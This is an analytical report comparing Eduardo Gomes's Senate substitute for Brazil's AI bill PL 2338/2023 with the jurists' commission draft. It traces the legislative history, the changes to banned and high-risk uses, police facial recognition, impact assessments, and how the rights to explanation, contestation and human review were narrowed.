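# Eduardo Gomes's substitute for Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023) compared with the jurists' commission draft

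## The jurists' draft and the texts Gomes wrote from it

PL 2338/2023 is a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) to regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed it on 3 May 2023, based on a draft that a commission of jurists had delivered in December 2022. Senator Eduardo Gomes was its rapporteur, the member who reports on a bill and proposes changes to it, and he rewrote it several times in 2024. On 10 December 2024 the Senate passed his substitute (*substitutivo*), a full replacement text. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, where it was still under discussion in October 2026. The jurists wanted one law that would both give rights to everyone affected by an AI system and put heavier duties on the more dangerous uses. Gomes kept both aims but changed the balance between them.

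### The commission and the filed bill

On 3 February 2022, three AI bills began moving through the Senate together, including PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had already passed. Two weeks later, Pacheco set up a commission of jurists to help draft a substitute for all three. Pacheco (2023) writes in the justification attached to the filed bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, that he did this at the suggestion of Gomes, who later rewrote the jurists' draft.

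Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, one of Brazil's highest courts, chaired the eighteen-member commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur. Several members were data protection specialists, among them Danilo Doneda, Bruno Bioni and Miriam Wimmer, which may help explain why the draft gives individuals rights much like those in Brazil's data protection law. The commission held public hearings and an international seminar, and heard more than seventy specialists from civil society, government, universities and business. It also received 102 written submissions and had the Senate's legislative advisers study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. It delivered its report and draft law on 6 December 2022.

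Pacheco and Gomes describe the filed bill's relation to the jurists' draft slightly differently. Pacheco thanks the jurists for the final text "which I now present". Gomes (2024), in *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, says that the bill used their draft "in large measure", which leaves room for changes, though he names none. The form did differ, because the commission was asked to write a substitute for bills already in the Senate and Pacheco filed a new bill.

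The jurists' draft, as filed, has 45 articles in nine chapters. In his justification, Pacheco describes the design as combining risk-based regulation with a rights-based model. Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses of a system. Under the draft, the company that provides a system must make a preliminary assessment of its risk class before selling or using it. The draft bans uses of excessive risk and permits high-risk uses on stricter terms, including an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a documented study of the system's effects on rights and of the measures against harm. Rights-based regulation gives affected people claims against whoever makes or uses the system, whatever its risk class.

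Some rights, such as the right to know that one is dealing with a machine, apply to every interaction. Others, such as the right to contest a decision or ask for human review, apply when the system has relevant legal effects or significantly affects a person's interests. These stronger rights therefore depend on how the system affects the person, and they can apply even if it is not on the high-risk list. Companies likewise have to take general measures for all systems and further ones for high-risk systems. Pacheco starts from the premise that protecting rights and developing the economy do not conflict, since clear rules also give firms legal certainty.

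### Gomes's texts and the pressure on them

In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI, known as the CTIA, at Pacheco's request, and Gomes became its rapporteur on 23 August. The committee held ten hearings between 17 October and 1 November. Five of the jurists, Mendes included, spoke at the first of them. The texts came the following year, and most of the dates below come from the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*:

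- 24 April 2024: the preliminary text, which Gomes published to gather suggestions and criticism. His June report mentions it without a date, and the official entry for the committee's meeting that day lists only correspondence.
- 7 June: the first full report, with a complete substitute attached (the June 2024 report).
- 18 June: a new report, which accepts 16 amendments in full and 13 in part.
- 4 July: a revised version, with 21 amendments accepted in full and 20 in part.
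- 28 November: another revision, which Gomes read to the committee, with 26 in full and 29 in part.
- 3 and 5 December: two further revisions. The committee approved the second on 5 December as Amendment 199, with 27 amendments accepted in full and 58 in part.
- 10 December: the full Senate passed Amendment 199 with one change of wording, in article 44 (the approved text).

Creators pressed their case early. On 8 April 2024, a group that included the newspaper association ANJ and the royalty collector Ecad asked for provisions to protect artists, authors and journalists. A film workers' union followed in May.

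After the June report, the pressure came mostly through amendments. The bill had drawn six by 7 June, 99 by the end of 18 June and 198 by the committee's vote. Senator Alessandro Vieira filed fourteen on a single day, on subjects including children, public participation and developers' duties, and Senator Laércio Oliveira filed twenty a week later. Speakers at three hearings at the start of July came from software and industry associations, Google Brasil, the bankers' federation Febraban, the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede and the union federation CUT. The singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat also appeared in person. Gomes read his next version the day after the last hearing. The committee was due to consider the bill on 9 July but postponed it after Senator Marcos Rogério asked to put off both the debate and the vote. Little then happened in public until late November,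 apart from a September hearing on self-regulation with speakers from the industry confederation CNI and two Washington organisations.

The last week was the busiest. Senators filed 47 amendments on 2 December, and the number Gomes accepted in part doubled between 28 November and 5 December. The 2 December amendments he took up all came from five senators on the right or centre-right: Marcos Rogério, Carlos Portinho, Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Efraim Filho. He took up none of the four that Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho of the Workers' Party filed that day. He also moved four earlier amendments from full to partial acceptance, including two of Vieira's, one on developers' legal duties and one on APIs, the interfaces through which companies offer access to their models. However, he now accepted in full a Vieira amendment that extended the duties for general-purpose models to generative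 AI. These counts don't measure how much each amendment mattered, but they suggest that the late concessions went mainly to the right and centre-right.

The substitute changed little in the plenary vote. Senators filed 45 more amendments. The sponsor of 14 withdrew them, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. Four senators voted against the substitute: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

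### What Gomes said he kept

By June 2024 the committee had ten bills before it. Gomes chose Pacheco's as the base because it was the broadest and the only one to combine general principles with detailed, binding rules. Five of the others, including PL 21/2020, mostly stated principles that he judged Pacheco's bill already covered. The remaining four dealt with narrow subjects, such as the use of dead people's images or AI in medicine and law. Senator Marcos Pontes had also offered a rival substitute of 22 articles, but Gomes adopted only its principles.

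His report then lists fourteen things that the substitute keeps from the bill. The first seven are the rights-based approach, risk-based regulation, the preliminary assessment, the banned class, the high-risk class, the governance rules for AI systems in general and the algorithmic impact assessment. The other seven are codes of good practice, the reporting of serious incidents, a competent authority, administrative penalties, measures to encourage innovation, copyright rules and a public database of AI.

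The list is accurate about which topics Gomes kept, but he barely changed some of the provisions and largely rewrote others. He kept the twelve criteria for setting a penalty word for word, but expanded the copyright rules from a single article permitting certain uses of protected works into a section on disclosure, refusal and payment. The civil liability chapter is the only one of the nine missing from the list, because Gomes chose to rely on the Civil Code and the Consumer Protection Code instead.

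### The two structures side by side

The June substitute has twelve chapters. The first seven cover the same subjects as the jurists' first seven, in the same order. Gomes split up the jurists' long eighth chapter, which covered the regulator, penalties, innovation, copyright and the database.

| Jurists' draft | June 2024 report | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| I. Preliminary provisions | I | Exemptions from the law; 27 definitions instead of 8 |
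| II. Rights | II | Separate sections for rights in all cases and rights in weightier ones |
| III. Risk categories | III | Revised lists of banned and high-risk uses |
| IV. Governance | IV | Fewer duties for all systems; new section on general-purpose and generative AI |
| V. Civil liability | V | Reliance on existing codes |
| VI. Codes of good practice | VI | New section on self-regulation by industry bodies |
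| VII. Serious incidents | VII | Threats to democracy and information integrity added |
| VIII. Supervision, penalties, innovation, copyright, database | VIII. Database; IX. Supervision; X. Innovation, work, copyright | A national regulatory system, the SIA; labour rules; help for small firms |
| No equivalent | XI. Action by public authorities | Guidelines for government, training and education |
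| IX. Final provisions | XII | Later start for most of the law |

The substitute shows signs of haste. It has two sets of articles 32 to 34, one on general-purpose AI and one on liability, and its numbering jumps from 46 to 52. A clause in the final chapter brings "Chapter VIII" into force at once so that the government can designate the regulator. But Chapter VIII of Gomes's text covers the database. The jurists' Chapter VIII deals with the regulator, so the reference looks like a leftover from the older structure.

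The jurists' draft would take effect one year after publication. Most of the June text would take effect after 730 days, but its bans and its rules on general-purpose and generative AI would take effect after only 180.

Chapter IV, on governance, shows most plainly how weight moved from duties for everyone towards duties by risk class. The jurists required six measures for every AI system:

- transparency when people interact with it;
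- transparency about how the organisation governs it;
- data management to prevent discriminatory bias;
- lawful handling of personal data, with privacy built in from the design stage;
- proper separation of training, testing and validation data;
- information security.

Gomes's general list has three measures: the two kinds of transparency, and security. Bias remains only as something the governance measures must address and the organisation must be open about. Data protection law would still apply to personal data, so the shorter list removes less protection there than it appears to. But sector regulators could relax or waive even these three measures, within general rules set by the central authority.

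Gomes expanded the list of measures for high-risk systems from five to nine. He added a governance officer, a procedure for reporting malfunctions, and a requirement that training data be representative, complete and free of errors. He also softened the standard by asking companies to make "reasonable efforts" in line with the state of the art, and let sector regulators relax the measures.

Gomes kept the jurists' four steps for the impact assessment (preparation, risk identification, mitigation and monitoring) and their precautionary rule that assessors must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence where harm may be irreversible. But he dropped the requirement that assessors be functionally independent, and he left the minimum contents of the published conclusions to later regulation.

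Gomes also loosened the rules for government use. The jurists required a public consultation and a hearing before any public body used a high-risk system, while Gomes required only a consultation, and only for systems that might have discriminatory effects. For biometric systems, the jurists required a prior legal act with safeguards and barred processing data on race, colour or ethnicity unless a law expressly allowed it. The June text replaced both conditions with an impact assessment and a general protection against discrimination. It kept the rule that a public body must stop using a system if it cannot remove or substantially reduce the system's risks.

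By contrast, the new section on general-purpose AI (models that can serve many different tasks) adds duties for developers. They would have to test for foreseeable harm to rights, the environment and the democratic process, with independent experts involved, and document the risks that remain. These duties would apply even to free and open-source models. The jurists' draft mentions general-purpose systems only in setting out what their preliminary assessment must include.

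### The bill in the Chamber

The rapporteur in the Chamber is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a Progressistas deputy from Paraíba. Any change he makes would send the bill back to the Senate, which gives the two houses a reason to settle the text beforehand. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reports that Motta made the bill's progress conditional on talks with the Senate. Ribeiro was still preparing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By mid-July the vote had slipped until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reports that Ribeiro remained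 rapporteur during the campaign. On 1 October, three days before the first round of voting, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached.

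## Which AI systems are covered, banned or classed as high risk

Both the jurists' draft and Gomes's substitute classify AI systems by use. Under the June 2024 text, the same face-matching program could be illegal on a street, high risk at a border and free of extra duties on a phone. These categories apply only to systems the law covers.

### Scope

The jurists' draft has no article on exclusions. Some uses fall outside it only because of how it defines its two regulated roles. Its definition of "operator" excludes anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and it defines a "provider" as someone who develops a system in order to market it or use it in a service. The draft makes no exception for defence. It also doesn't exempt companies that are still testing a product, since its general governance duties apply from a system's conception.

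The June text opens with three exemptions:

- systems that a person uses only for private, non-economic purposes, although the rules for general-purpose and generative AI still apply;
- systems developed and used solely for national defence;
- research, testing and development with a purely scientific purpose, which must still follow consumer, data protection and environmental law.

Gomes later widened the exemptions in his supplementary vote of early December 2024, *Complementação de Voto*. The attached text exempts all research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, whether the purpose is scientific or commercial, but tests in real conditions stay under the law. It also exempts services that only store or carry data for AI systems, and it drops the limit on the private-use exemption. Gomes had told the committee on 28 November that the wider exemptions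 were meant to let people and companies experiment without an excessive regulatory burden (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024).

He refused to narrow the law's scope much further. In his second June report, printed in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024), he rejected an amendment by Senator Izalci Lucas that would have confined the whole law to high-risk systems. The law therefore still covers spellcheckers, spam filters, antivirus programs and computer opponents in video games, because none of his exemptions removes them, although he gives them as examples of AI that needs no specific regulation. This matters for the next step, which the jurists required of every system.

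### The preliminary assessment

If a provider concludes from its assessment under article 13 of the jurists' draft that a system is not high risk, the provider must keep a record of how it reached that conclusion. The authority can reclassify the system and order an impact assessment. A provider whose assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue may also face penalties.

The June text keeps the duty to assess systems and extends it in some ways. Developers and deployers must both carry out the assessment and keep the records for five years, whatever the result. But sector regulators may simplify or waive the assessment, within general rules set by the central authority. Companies also gain the right to defend themselves before the authority reclassifies a system.

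On 28 November Gomes made the assessment a voluntary good practice, with incentives for companies that carry it out. He told the committee that this would encourage companies to manage risks proactively instead of merely complying with a rule. In his December vote, he said more directly that he had loosened the rules on both assessments out of respect for economic freedom.

Making the preliminary assessment voluntary changes what triggers the high-risk duties. In the jurists' draft and the June text, a company must carry out an impact assessment if its preliminary assessment finds that the system is high risk. If the preliminary assessment is voluntary, the trigger has to be the law's list of high-risk uses, plus any that regulators add. A company that skips the preliminary assessment still has the duties if its system is on the list, but the regulator may have no record of whether the company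 considered the question or why it decided that the duties did not apply. The jurists' draft required a record when a provider judged that its system was not high risk.

Some senators thought even the voluntary version of the assessment was too burdensome or unclear. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed Amendment 171 to make clearer that the assessment was optional. Gomes rejected it, along with three similar amendments, because he had already loosened the rules considerably.

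Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) wants the Chamber to make the assessment compulsory again. It argues that this could not hold back innovation, because the bill already exempts research and testing before release. It also accepts lighter assessment rules for small and medium-sized firms. The exemption is a good answer to worries about prototypes, but it does less for a firm that releases many trivial tools, which would have to assess each one. The waivers in the June text could have dealt with that problem.

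### Banned uses

Article 14 of the jurists' draft bans three uses of AI. Two involve manipulation, through subliminal techniques or by exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups, such as children or disabled people. The third is social scoring by government, which is banned only where it is "illegitimate or disproportionate". Social scoring here means giving people a universal score for their behaviour or personality that decides their access to goods, services and public policies.

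Gomes kept the jurists' social scoring ban word for word. He rewrote the other two bans to depend on actual or likely harm to health, safety or other fundamental rights, including the rights of third parties. The jurists' draft had also covered behaviour "against the foundations of this Law", a phrase so broad that companies could hardly know what it prohibited.

His June list has seven entries. Three are new bans, and the seventh is remote biometric identification, which the jurists had restricted in a separate article. The new bans cover:

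- **Child sexual abuse material.** The June text bans systems that enable people to produce or spread it, or that make it easier to create. Gomes's December summary instead describes systems whose purpose is to do this. That wording would be less likely to catch a general image generator that some people misuse.
- **Crime-risk profiling.** The June text bans systems that assess people's personality, characteristics or past behaviour to estimate whether they will commit a crime or reoffend. The jurists had classed this as high risk, so police could have used it subject to extra duties.
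- **Autonomous weapons.** These are systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

Two of these bans are weaker than they look. The June high-risk list still includes tools that administrative authorities use to predict offences from profiles of individuals. Read literally, the ban on crime-risk profiling would seem to prohibit these tools.

The second problem is that the bill exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence, although Gomes's second June report presents the new ban on autonomous weapons as total. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) had called the preliminary text's provisions on these weapons surprisingly permissive. Together, the ban and the exemption would prohibit autonomous weapons for police forces and private users but still allow purely military ones.

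On 18 June Gomes accepted an amendment by Senator Alessandro Vieira that extended the bans on deploying or using prohibited systems to cover developing them. He rejected another Vieira amendment, which would have banned social scoring even when the score was not universal, arguing that the law should not restrict the AI that government already uses to deal with citizens. The bans on autonomous weapons and crime prediction appear to have remained in the text the Senate passed, since Vilela lists both in an article on that text for *BSB Capital*.

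### Facial recognition by police

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by their physical traits, as live facial recognition cameras do. The jurists' draft allowed police to use it continuously in public spaces only if Congress passed a specific federal law and a judge authorised the use in connection with an individual criminal case. Even then, police could use it only for crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, to find victims or missing people, or when someone was caught committing a crime. The draft would have worked as a moratorium on this use until Congress passed that law.

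The June text bans real-time remote identification in public spaces, with four exceptions:

- criminal investigations and trials, with a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable signs that the person was involved, no other way to obtain the evidence, and an offence above the least serious class;
- searches for victims or missing people, and serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety;
- people caught committing crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, provided police tell a judge immediately;
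- the recapture of fugitives, and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other court orders.

The substitute drops the requirement for a specific federal law, so police could use the technology as soon as the bans took effect. Only the first exception requires a judge to approve the use of the cameras beforehand. The fourth exception may matter most in practice, because a camera system has to scan everyone who walks past to find one wanted person, and a large city always has outstanding warrants.

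Gomes also weakened a safeguard against mistaken matches. The jurists wanted an official to review each match before anyone acted against the person identified. The June text still requires the review, but doesn't say it must come before any action. Vieira proposed restoring that requirement, and Senator Fabiano Contarato proposed tighter limits on the technology as a whole. Gomes accepted both amendments only in part, by adding a reference to the data protection law. That law largely exempts data processing done solely for public security, so it is unclear how much the reference adds.

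In other respects Gomes's June text is stricter than the draft. Its first exception includes a necessity test that the draft lacks, and its ban also applies outside public security, the only area the jurists' article covered. A shopping centre that ran live facial recognition on its visitors would probably break the law under the June text, whereas the draft would have classed the system as high risk.

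Coalizão Direitos na Rede's first objection to the preliminary text concerned police facial recognition, and it cited violations of the rights of marginalised people in Brazil. Gomes does not answer this objection directly in his reports. He writes that the massive use of biometric identification has shown that it generally has no potential for significant harm, but he gives no figures. His claim is plausible for unlocking a phone, but it has little bearing on what happens when police stop the wrong person.

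### The high-risk list

The jurists listed fourteen high-risk uses and Gomes's June text lists thirteen. The totals are close, but most of the entries changed.

| Use | Jurists' draft (art. 17) | June 2024 text (art. 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Safety devices | Only with relevant risk to people's safety and of interrupting essential services |
| Education | Admission, assessment and monitoring of students | Same |
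| Employment | Hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring | Same |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public and private services | Same |
| Credit scoring | Listed | Missing |
| Emergency services | Dispatch and priorities | Nearly the same |
| Justice | Systems that help judges investigate facts and apply the law | Only with risk to individual liberties and the democratic rule of law; administrative tasks excluded |
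| Autonomous vehicles | Where they may endanger people | Only in public spaces, with relevant risk |
| Health | All applications | Only help with diagnosis and procedures, with relevant risk |
| Biometrics | All identification systems | Only emotion recognition |
| Criminal investigation and public security | Listed, especially individual risk assessment | Crime-risk profiling banned; no general entry |
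| Analysis of crime data | Listed | Nearly the same |
| Investigations by administrative authorities | Listed | Same |
| Migration and borders | All management and control | Only decisions on who may enter |
| Content recommendation by platforms | Not listed | Listed |

In his second June report, Gomes says he revised almost every entry to avoid placing whole sectors under the stricter rules. A hospital's scheduling software, for example, would be high risk under the jurists' wording but not under his. He also excluded intermediate technologies that neither influence nor determine a result. His wording makes it less certain which systems are high risk. A developer can tell whether its product is a health application, but whether the risk is "relevant" is a matter of judgement, and the company makes that judgement first.

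The change to biometrics opened a gap for searches of recorded footage. The June ban covers only real-time identification, so it does not apply if police search footage for a face a week later. The high-risk entry on biometrics applies only if the system also reads emotions. The entry on crime data might cover some of these searches. Public bodies, but not private users, would still have to carry out an impact assessment before using a biometric system.

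The coalition had already asked Gomes to restore part of the jurists' list when it commented on the preliminary text. Other critics wanted fewer entries. Lucas proposed deleting the entry on critical infrastructure and, in a separate amendment, the whole list. Gomes rejected both amendments.

### Credit scoring and content recommendation

In his first June report, Gomes wrote that credit scoring should remain high risk, but the list attached to the report leaves it out. Senator Carlos Viana, who chaired the committee, had proposed removing it from the list and narrowing the entry on biometrics. Gomes agreed only to narrow the biometrics entry, writing that credit scoring undeniably has relevant consequences for the people affected.

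The omission of credit scoring from the high-risk list could have been a drafting mistake, since the text has several. Vieira filed Amendment 48 to put it back, with an exception for fraud detection. In his second June report, Gomes repeated that credit scoring should remain high risk, but a few pages later he rejected the amendment without giving a reason, so a simple oversight is hard to believe. He did not accept it in November or December either, which suggests that the approved text also leaves credit scoring out. Some scoring might still count as high risk if regulators treat credit as an essential private service or add scoring to the list themselves.

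The June text added content recommendation to the high-risk list, and the December text removed it. The category covered the large-scale, automated production, recommendation and distribution of content by internet platforms that aim to maximise users' time and engagement. Gomes argued that these systems could skew political debate and confine people to groups that repeat the same ideas.

Gomes deleted the entry in the last week in committee, after three senators, Marcos Rogério, Jesus and Lucas, proposed removing it. Brasil de Fato reported resistance to the bill from the industry confederation CNI, Google and Meta. Gomes now called the entry excessively generic and said that the law must never be used to restrict freedom of expression. The first reason is more convincing, since "production, curation, dissemination" could cover a newspaper's website as well as a social network. But he could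 have narrowed the entry, as he had narrowed others.

Senator Rogério Carvalho proposed such a narrower version, covering only platforms that children use or are likely to use. Gomes rejected it, saying the list of bans already protected minors. But the ban that protects them concerns sexual abuse material and would not apply to a feed that keeps a child awake or promotes self-harm.

### Who can change the list

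Under the jurists' draft, the competent authority could add new uses to both the banned and the high-risk lists if at least one of nine criteria applied. These included the number of people affected, harm that is hard to reverse and effects on vulnerable groups. The authority first had to consult the relevant sector regulator and the public, hold a public hearing and analyse the effects of the change.

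Gomes's June text lets the SIA, his national system of regulators, update the list of high-risk uses but not the list of banned ones, so a new ban would need a new law. Sector regulators could also declare that a use is not high risk, whereas the jurists' draft only allowed uses to be added. Gomes replaced the jurists' compulsory public hearing with a general requirement for public participation.

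Gomes defended regulators' power to add uses to the list. Viana wanted to remove that power, and Gomes replied that technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. In December he also argued that a closed list would give companies with dangerous but unlisted uses an unfair advantage over competitors whose uses were listed. He partly accepted an amendment by Jesus that requires regulators to justify each addition.

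The June text had twelve criteria for new high-risk uses, but two of the most far-reaching were later dropped. In November Gomes accepted Lucas's Amendment 104, which removed the criterion of large-scale use. He said the criterion could impose a heavy burden because most AI systems are trained on large amounts of data. This misreads his own text, which did not mention training data in that criterion and instead measured how many people a system affects, over what area, for how long and how often.

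The other was risk to the integrity of information, freedom of expression and the democratic process. In early December Gomes refused to delete it, noting that the United Nations, UNESCO and the G20 recognise the concept. Brasil de Fato reports that he soon removed it at the opposition's request, as part of a deal to let the bill advance. A critic quoted in the article said this further weakened the text, though perhaps harmlessly, because information integrity remains among the law's foundations.

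### Duties for high-risk systems

The main duty for a high-risk system is the algorithmic impact assessment. Gomes's substitute keeps the four steps in the jurists' draft but drops the requirement that assessors be functionally independent, which would have let an employee report a serious risk without taking orders from the product team. It requires only that assessors have technical, scientific, regulatory and legal knowledge. Both texts let regulators require outside assessors in some cases, so under the substitute assessors must be independent only when a regulator requires it.

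The jurists also required assessors to record the results of tests for effects on rights, especially discrimination. The June list of minimum contents omits these results and instead includes a risk plan with targets and named responsibilities. Such a plan is useful for managing a system but gives a regulator less information about whether the system treats people fairly.

The rules on public participation, by contrast, became stricter. The jurists' draft let the authority require it for the initial assessment, and the first June text called for it "whenever possible". Gomes then accepted an amendment by Vieira that required it by default, with exceptions for regulators to define. But he rejected Vieira's proposal that companies, like public bodies, must stop using a high-risk system if they cannot remove or substantially reduce its risks.

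The later changes mostly reduced the bill's obligations. In June Gomes exempted distributors from the assessment, since they neither design a system nor decide how to use it. By December he had partly accepted ten amendments from six senators to remove what he called excessive requirements. In a study of the approved text, the industry federation of Minas Gerais (FIEMG, 2025) argues that the lack of a specific law itself creates legal uncertainty, and asks for clear rules that protect both innovation and fundamental rights.

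The June text required every company responsible for a high-risk system to appoint a governance officer, a person or committee that would deal with affected people and regulators and supervise compliance with the law. In November Gomes accepted four amendments from Marcos Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira that removed the post, because he wanted to leave companies free to organise themselves. Like the jurists' draft, the amended text has no such post, so companies would not have to name a contact for people affected by a high-risk system.

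## The rights of people affected by AI systems

Chapter II of the jurists' draft sets out the rights of people affected by AI systems and lets them defend those rights before a regulator or in court, individually or collectively. Gomes kept the chapter, and in July 2024 he rejected amendments by Carlos Viana and Marcos Pontes that would have deleted or limited the clause on regulators and courts. But by December, the rights to an explanation, to contest a result and to human review applied only to high-risk systems.

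### Two levels in the jurists' draft

Article 5 lists six rights: to information before interacting with AI, to an explanation, to contest results, to human participation in decisions, to non-discrimination, and to privacy. The articles that follow set different conditions for different rights.

Anyone affected by an AI system is entitled to information and an explanation. Article 8 covers recommendations and predictions as well as decisions, however minor. Read literally, it would let a listener ask why a music app had suggested a song and expect an answer within fifteen days.

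People can contest an AI system's result or have a human review it only if they show that it has relevant legal effects or significantly affects their interests. The second condition covers automated decisions that can do serious harm without changing anyone's legal position, as when a company rejects a job applicant.

The general list of rights includes human participation, but only two articles specify what it involves. Article 10 provides for human review. Article 11 requires a human to make the final decision where the effects would be irreversible or hard to reverse, or where life or physical safety is at risk.

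### How Gomes redrew the line

The June 2024 text has a general list of rights that apply at any level of risk (article 5) and a shorter list for systems that are high risk or produce "relevant legal effects" (article 6). Gomes put the rights to explanation, contestation and human review in the shorter list, which limited them to those systems.

The jurists used that phrase without defining it. Gomes defined it as negative legal consequences that modify, impede or extinguish something and affect fundamental rights and freedoms. He also dropped the jurists' alternative, a significant effect on a person's interests. The job applicant would therefore have to rely on the high-risk list, which covers recruitment.

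In July, Pontes and Laércio Oliveira proposed further changes to this part of the bill. Gomes rejected them, saying that he had already cut back the basic rights and placed the heavier obligations on systems that were high risk or had relevant legal effects. He called this "asymmetric regulation".

On 27 November Gomes went further and removed "relevant legal effects" as a trigger, so that article 6 covered only high-risk systems. He wrote that this would reinforce the asymmetric, risk-based logic and give companies more legal certainty. He also took human participation out of the general list of rights, on the grounds that the rights to explanation, review and contestation already covered it for high-risk systems.

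The approved text keeps both deletions (Senado Federal, 2024, revised copy of 19 December). "Relevant legal effects" still appears in the definitions, in the criteria for adding high-risk uses, and in a rule on explanation and human review for high-risk systems used by government or by companies that run public services. The phrase no longer gives anyone a right against other private companies. Human "determination" remains only as a general principle, which could guide a judge but lets an individual demand much less.

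| Right | Jurists' draft | June 2024 report | Approved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI use | Everyone, in advance | Everyone, in advance | Everyone |
| Privacy and data protection | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Non-discrimination | Everyone | Everyone, with a narrower definition | Everyone, with a narrower definition |
| Human participation | In the general list | In the general list | Removed |
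| Explanation | Everyone | High risk or relevant legal effects | High risk |
| Contestation and human review | Relevant legal effects or significant effect on interests | High risk or relevant legal effects | High risk |
| Final human decision in irreversible or life-threatening cases | Required | Absent | Absent |

People affected by high-risk systems can contest results more easily under Gomes's texts, which require only that the system be high risk. Under the jurists' draft, they would have had to show that the particular result was important enough to contest.

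### Notice and explanation

The jurists wanted companies to give people seven kinds of information before they signed a contract or used a system:

- that the interaction and the decision are automated;
- what the system does, and with what consequences for the person;
- who operates it, and under what governance measures;
- what part the system and the humans each play in the decision;
- what categories of personal data it uses;
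- what measures ensure security, non-discrimination and reliability, including accuracy;
- anything else that regulations require.

The jurists also wanted people to be told when a place used emotion recognition or sorted them by biometric traits. Gomes's June text replaces these provisions with a free, easily understood notice, with standard icons, that a person is dealing with AI. Systems used solely for cybersecurity and cyberdefence are exempt. The approved text also drops the word "prior", so a company could argue that it may give the notice during the interaction or afterwards.

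A short notice may serve most people better than a long one. Data Privacy Brasil (2026), a research organisation, points out in comments on a guide for AI users that companies' privacy policies and explanations are often long, generic or hard to understand. But the shorter notice leaves out some useful facts, such as how accurate the system is and whether a human takes part.

The right to an explanation lost detail more gradually. The jurists' draft required companies to explain the system's logic, how much it contributed to the decision, the data used and their source, and how the criteria were applied to the person, including their weights where appropriate. Companies also had to say how to contest the result and ask for human intervention. They had fifteen days to answer, with one extension of another fifteen in complex cases.

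Gomes's June text keeps nearly all of this content but makes it subject to trade and industrial secrecy, which the jurists' article does not mention. Companies would probably most want to withhold the weights, which a person could use to see which factor counted against them. The June text also replaces the fifteen-day limit with a "reasonable" time that depends on the system's complexity and the number of companies involved.

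The approved text also removes the list of what the information must contain. It requires only "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information and leaves the details to regulation. The authority must set deadlines and procedures that take company size into account. It could restore a fixed deadline, but until then people would have to argue about what counts as a reasonable time.

### Human review and human decisions

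Under the jurists' draft, a company can refuse human review of a decision only if that review is demonstrably impossible. It must then find another effective way to reconsider the decision, considering the affected person's arguments, and repair any harm.

The June text also excuses a company from a review that would take "disproportionate effort", though the company must still reconsider the decision by other means. The exception could weaken the right most where companies automate the most. A lender that makes a million decisions a year can say that reviewing the contested ones would take too much effort, although the volume is also why so many people need a review.

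The approved text moves the express exception for disproportionate effort from human review to "human supervision" of high-risk systems. This may help people who ask for a review, but companies can still invoke the context, the risk and the state of the art, which the text defines as reasonable and available technical means. When the exception applies, the alternative measures must be "effective", but they no longer have to include reconsidering a contested decision.

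In his June report, Gomes rejected a proposal that AI should only ever assist human decisions. He reasonably argued that some systems, such as those for electrical protection, act faster than people can react. The same argument counts against the jurists' article 11, because a system that cuts the power to prevent an electrocution makes a decision that bears on someone's life and cannot wait for a human to confirm it.

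But article 11 would also have applied where there is time to think, such as when a hospital decides who gets an organ transplant. An exception for emergencies would have met Gomes's objection. Instead, he left the article out of the June text, and the approved rights chapter has no equivalent.

Gomes also shortened the rules on supervision. The June text required the people supervising a system to be aware of the tendency to trust its results too much. In his November report, Gomes cited this danger when he rejected an amendment that would have taken human-supervised court systems off the high-risk list. But the text attached to the report no longer mentions the danger, and requires only that supervisors be able to understand, interpret, decide and intervene.

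In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), Coalizão Direitos na Rede proposes going further than the jurists did by keeping a high-risk system off the market if it does not allow human supervision or if supervision would take disproportionate effort. That would give companies a strong reason to design for supervision from the start. It would also rule out the fast protective systems that Gomes had in mind, if regulators classed them as high risk.

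### Unreasonable inferences and discrimination

Under article 9 of the jurists' draft, people could challenge inferences that were drawn from inadequate or abusive data, relied on imprecise or statistically unreliable methods, or failed to take proper account of the individual. Gomes's texts keep a general right to contest but leave out these specific grounds. A person could still make the same arguments, but a company could reply that its method was lawful and that the law sets no standard of statistical reliability for individual decisions.

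Article 9 also let people correct inaccurate data or have excessive data deleted. This loss is smaller because Brazil's 2018 data protection law (LGPD) already gives them those rights.

Gomes also changed the definition of discrimination. The jurists defined it as any distinction based on personal characteristics whose purpose or effect is to restrict the equal exercise of rights, and gave examples such as race, gender, social class and disability. Gomes's June text defines only "abusive or unlawful" discrimination, although it keeps the examples and adds profession. The approved text drops the examples. The list was never exhaustive, so no group loses protection outright, but someone whom a system disadvantages because of social class can no longer point to an express mention of it.

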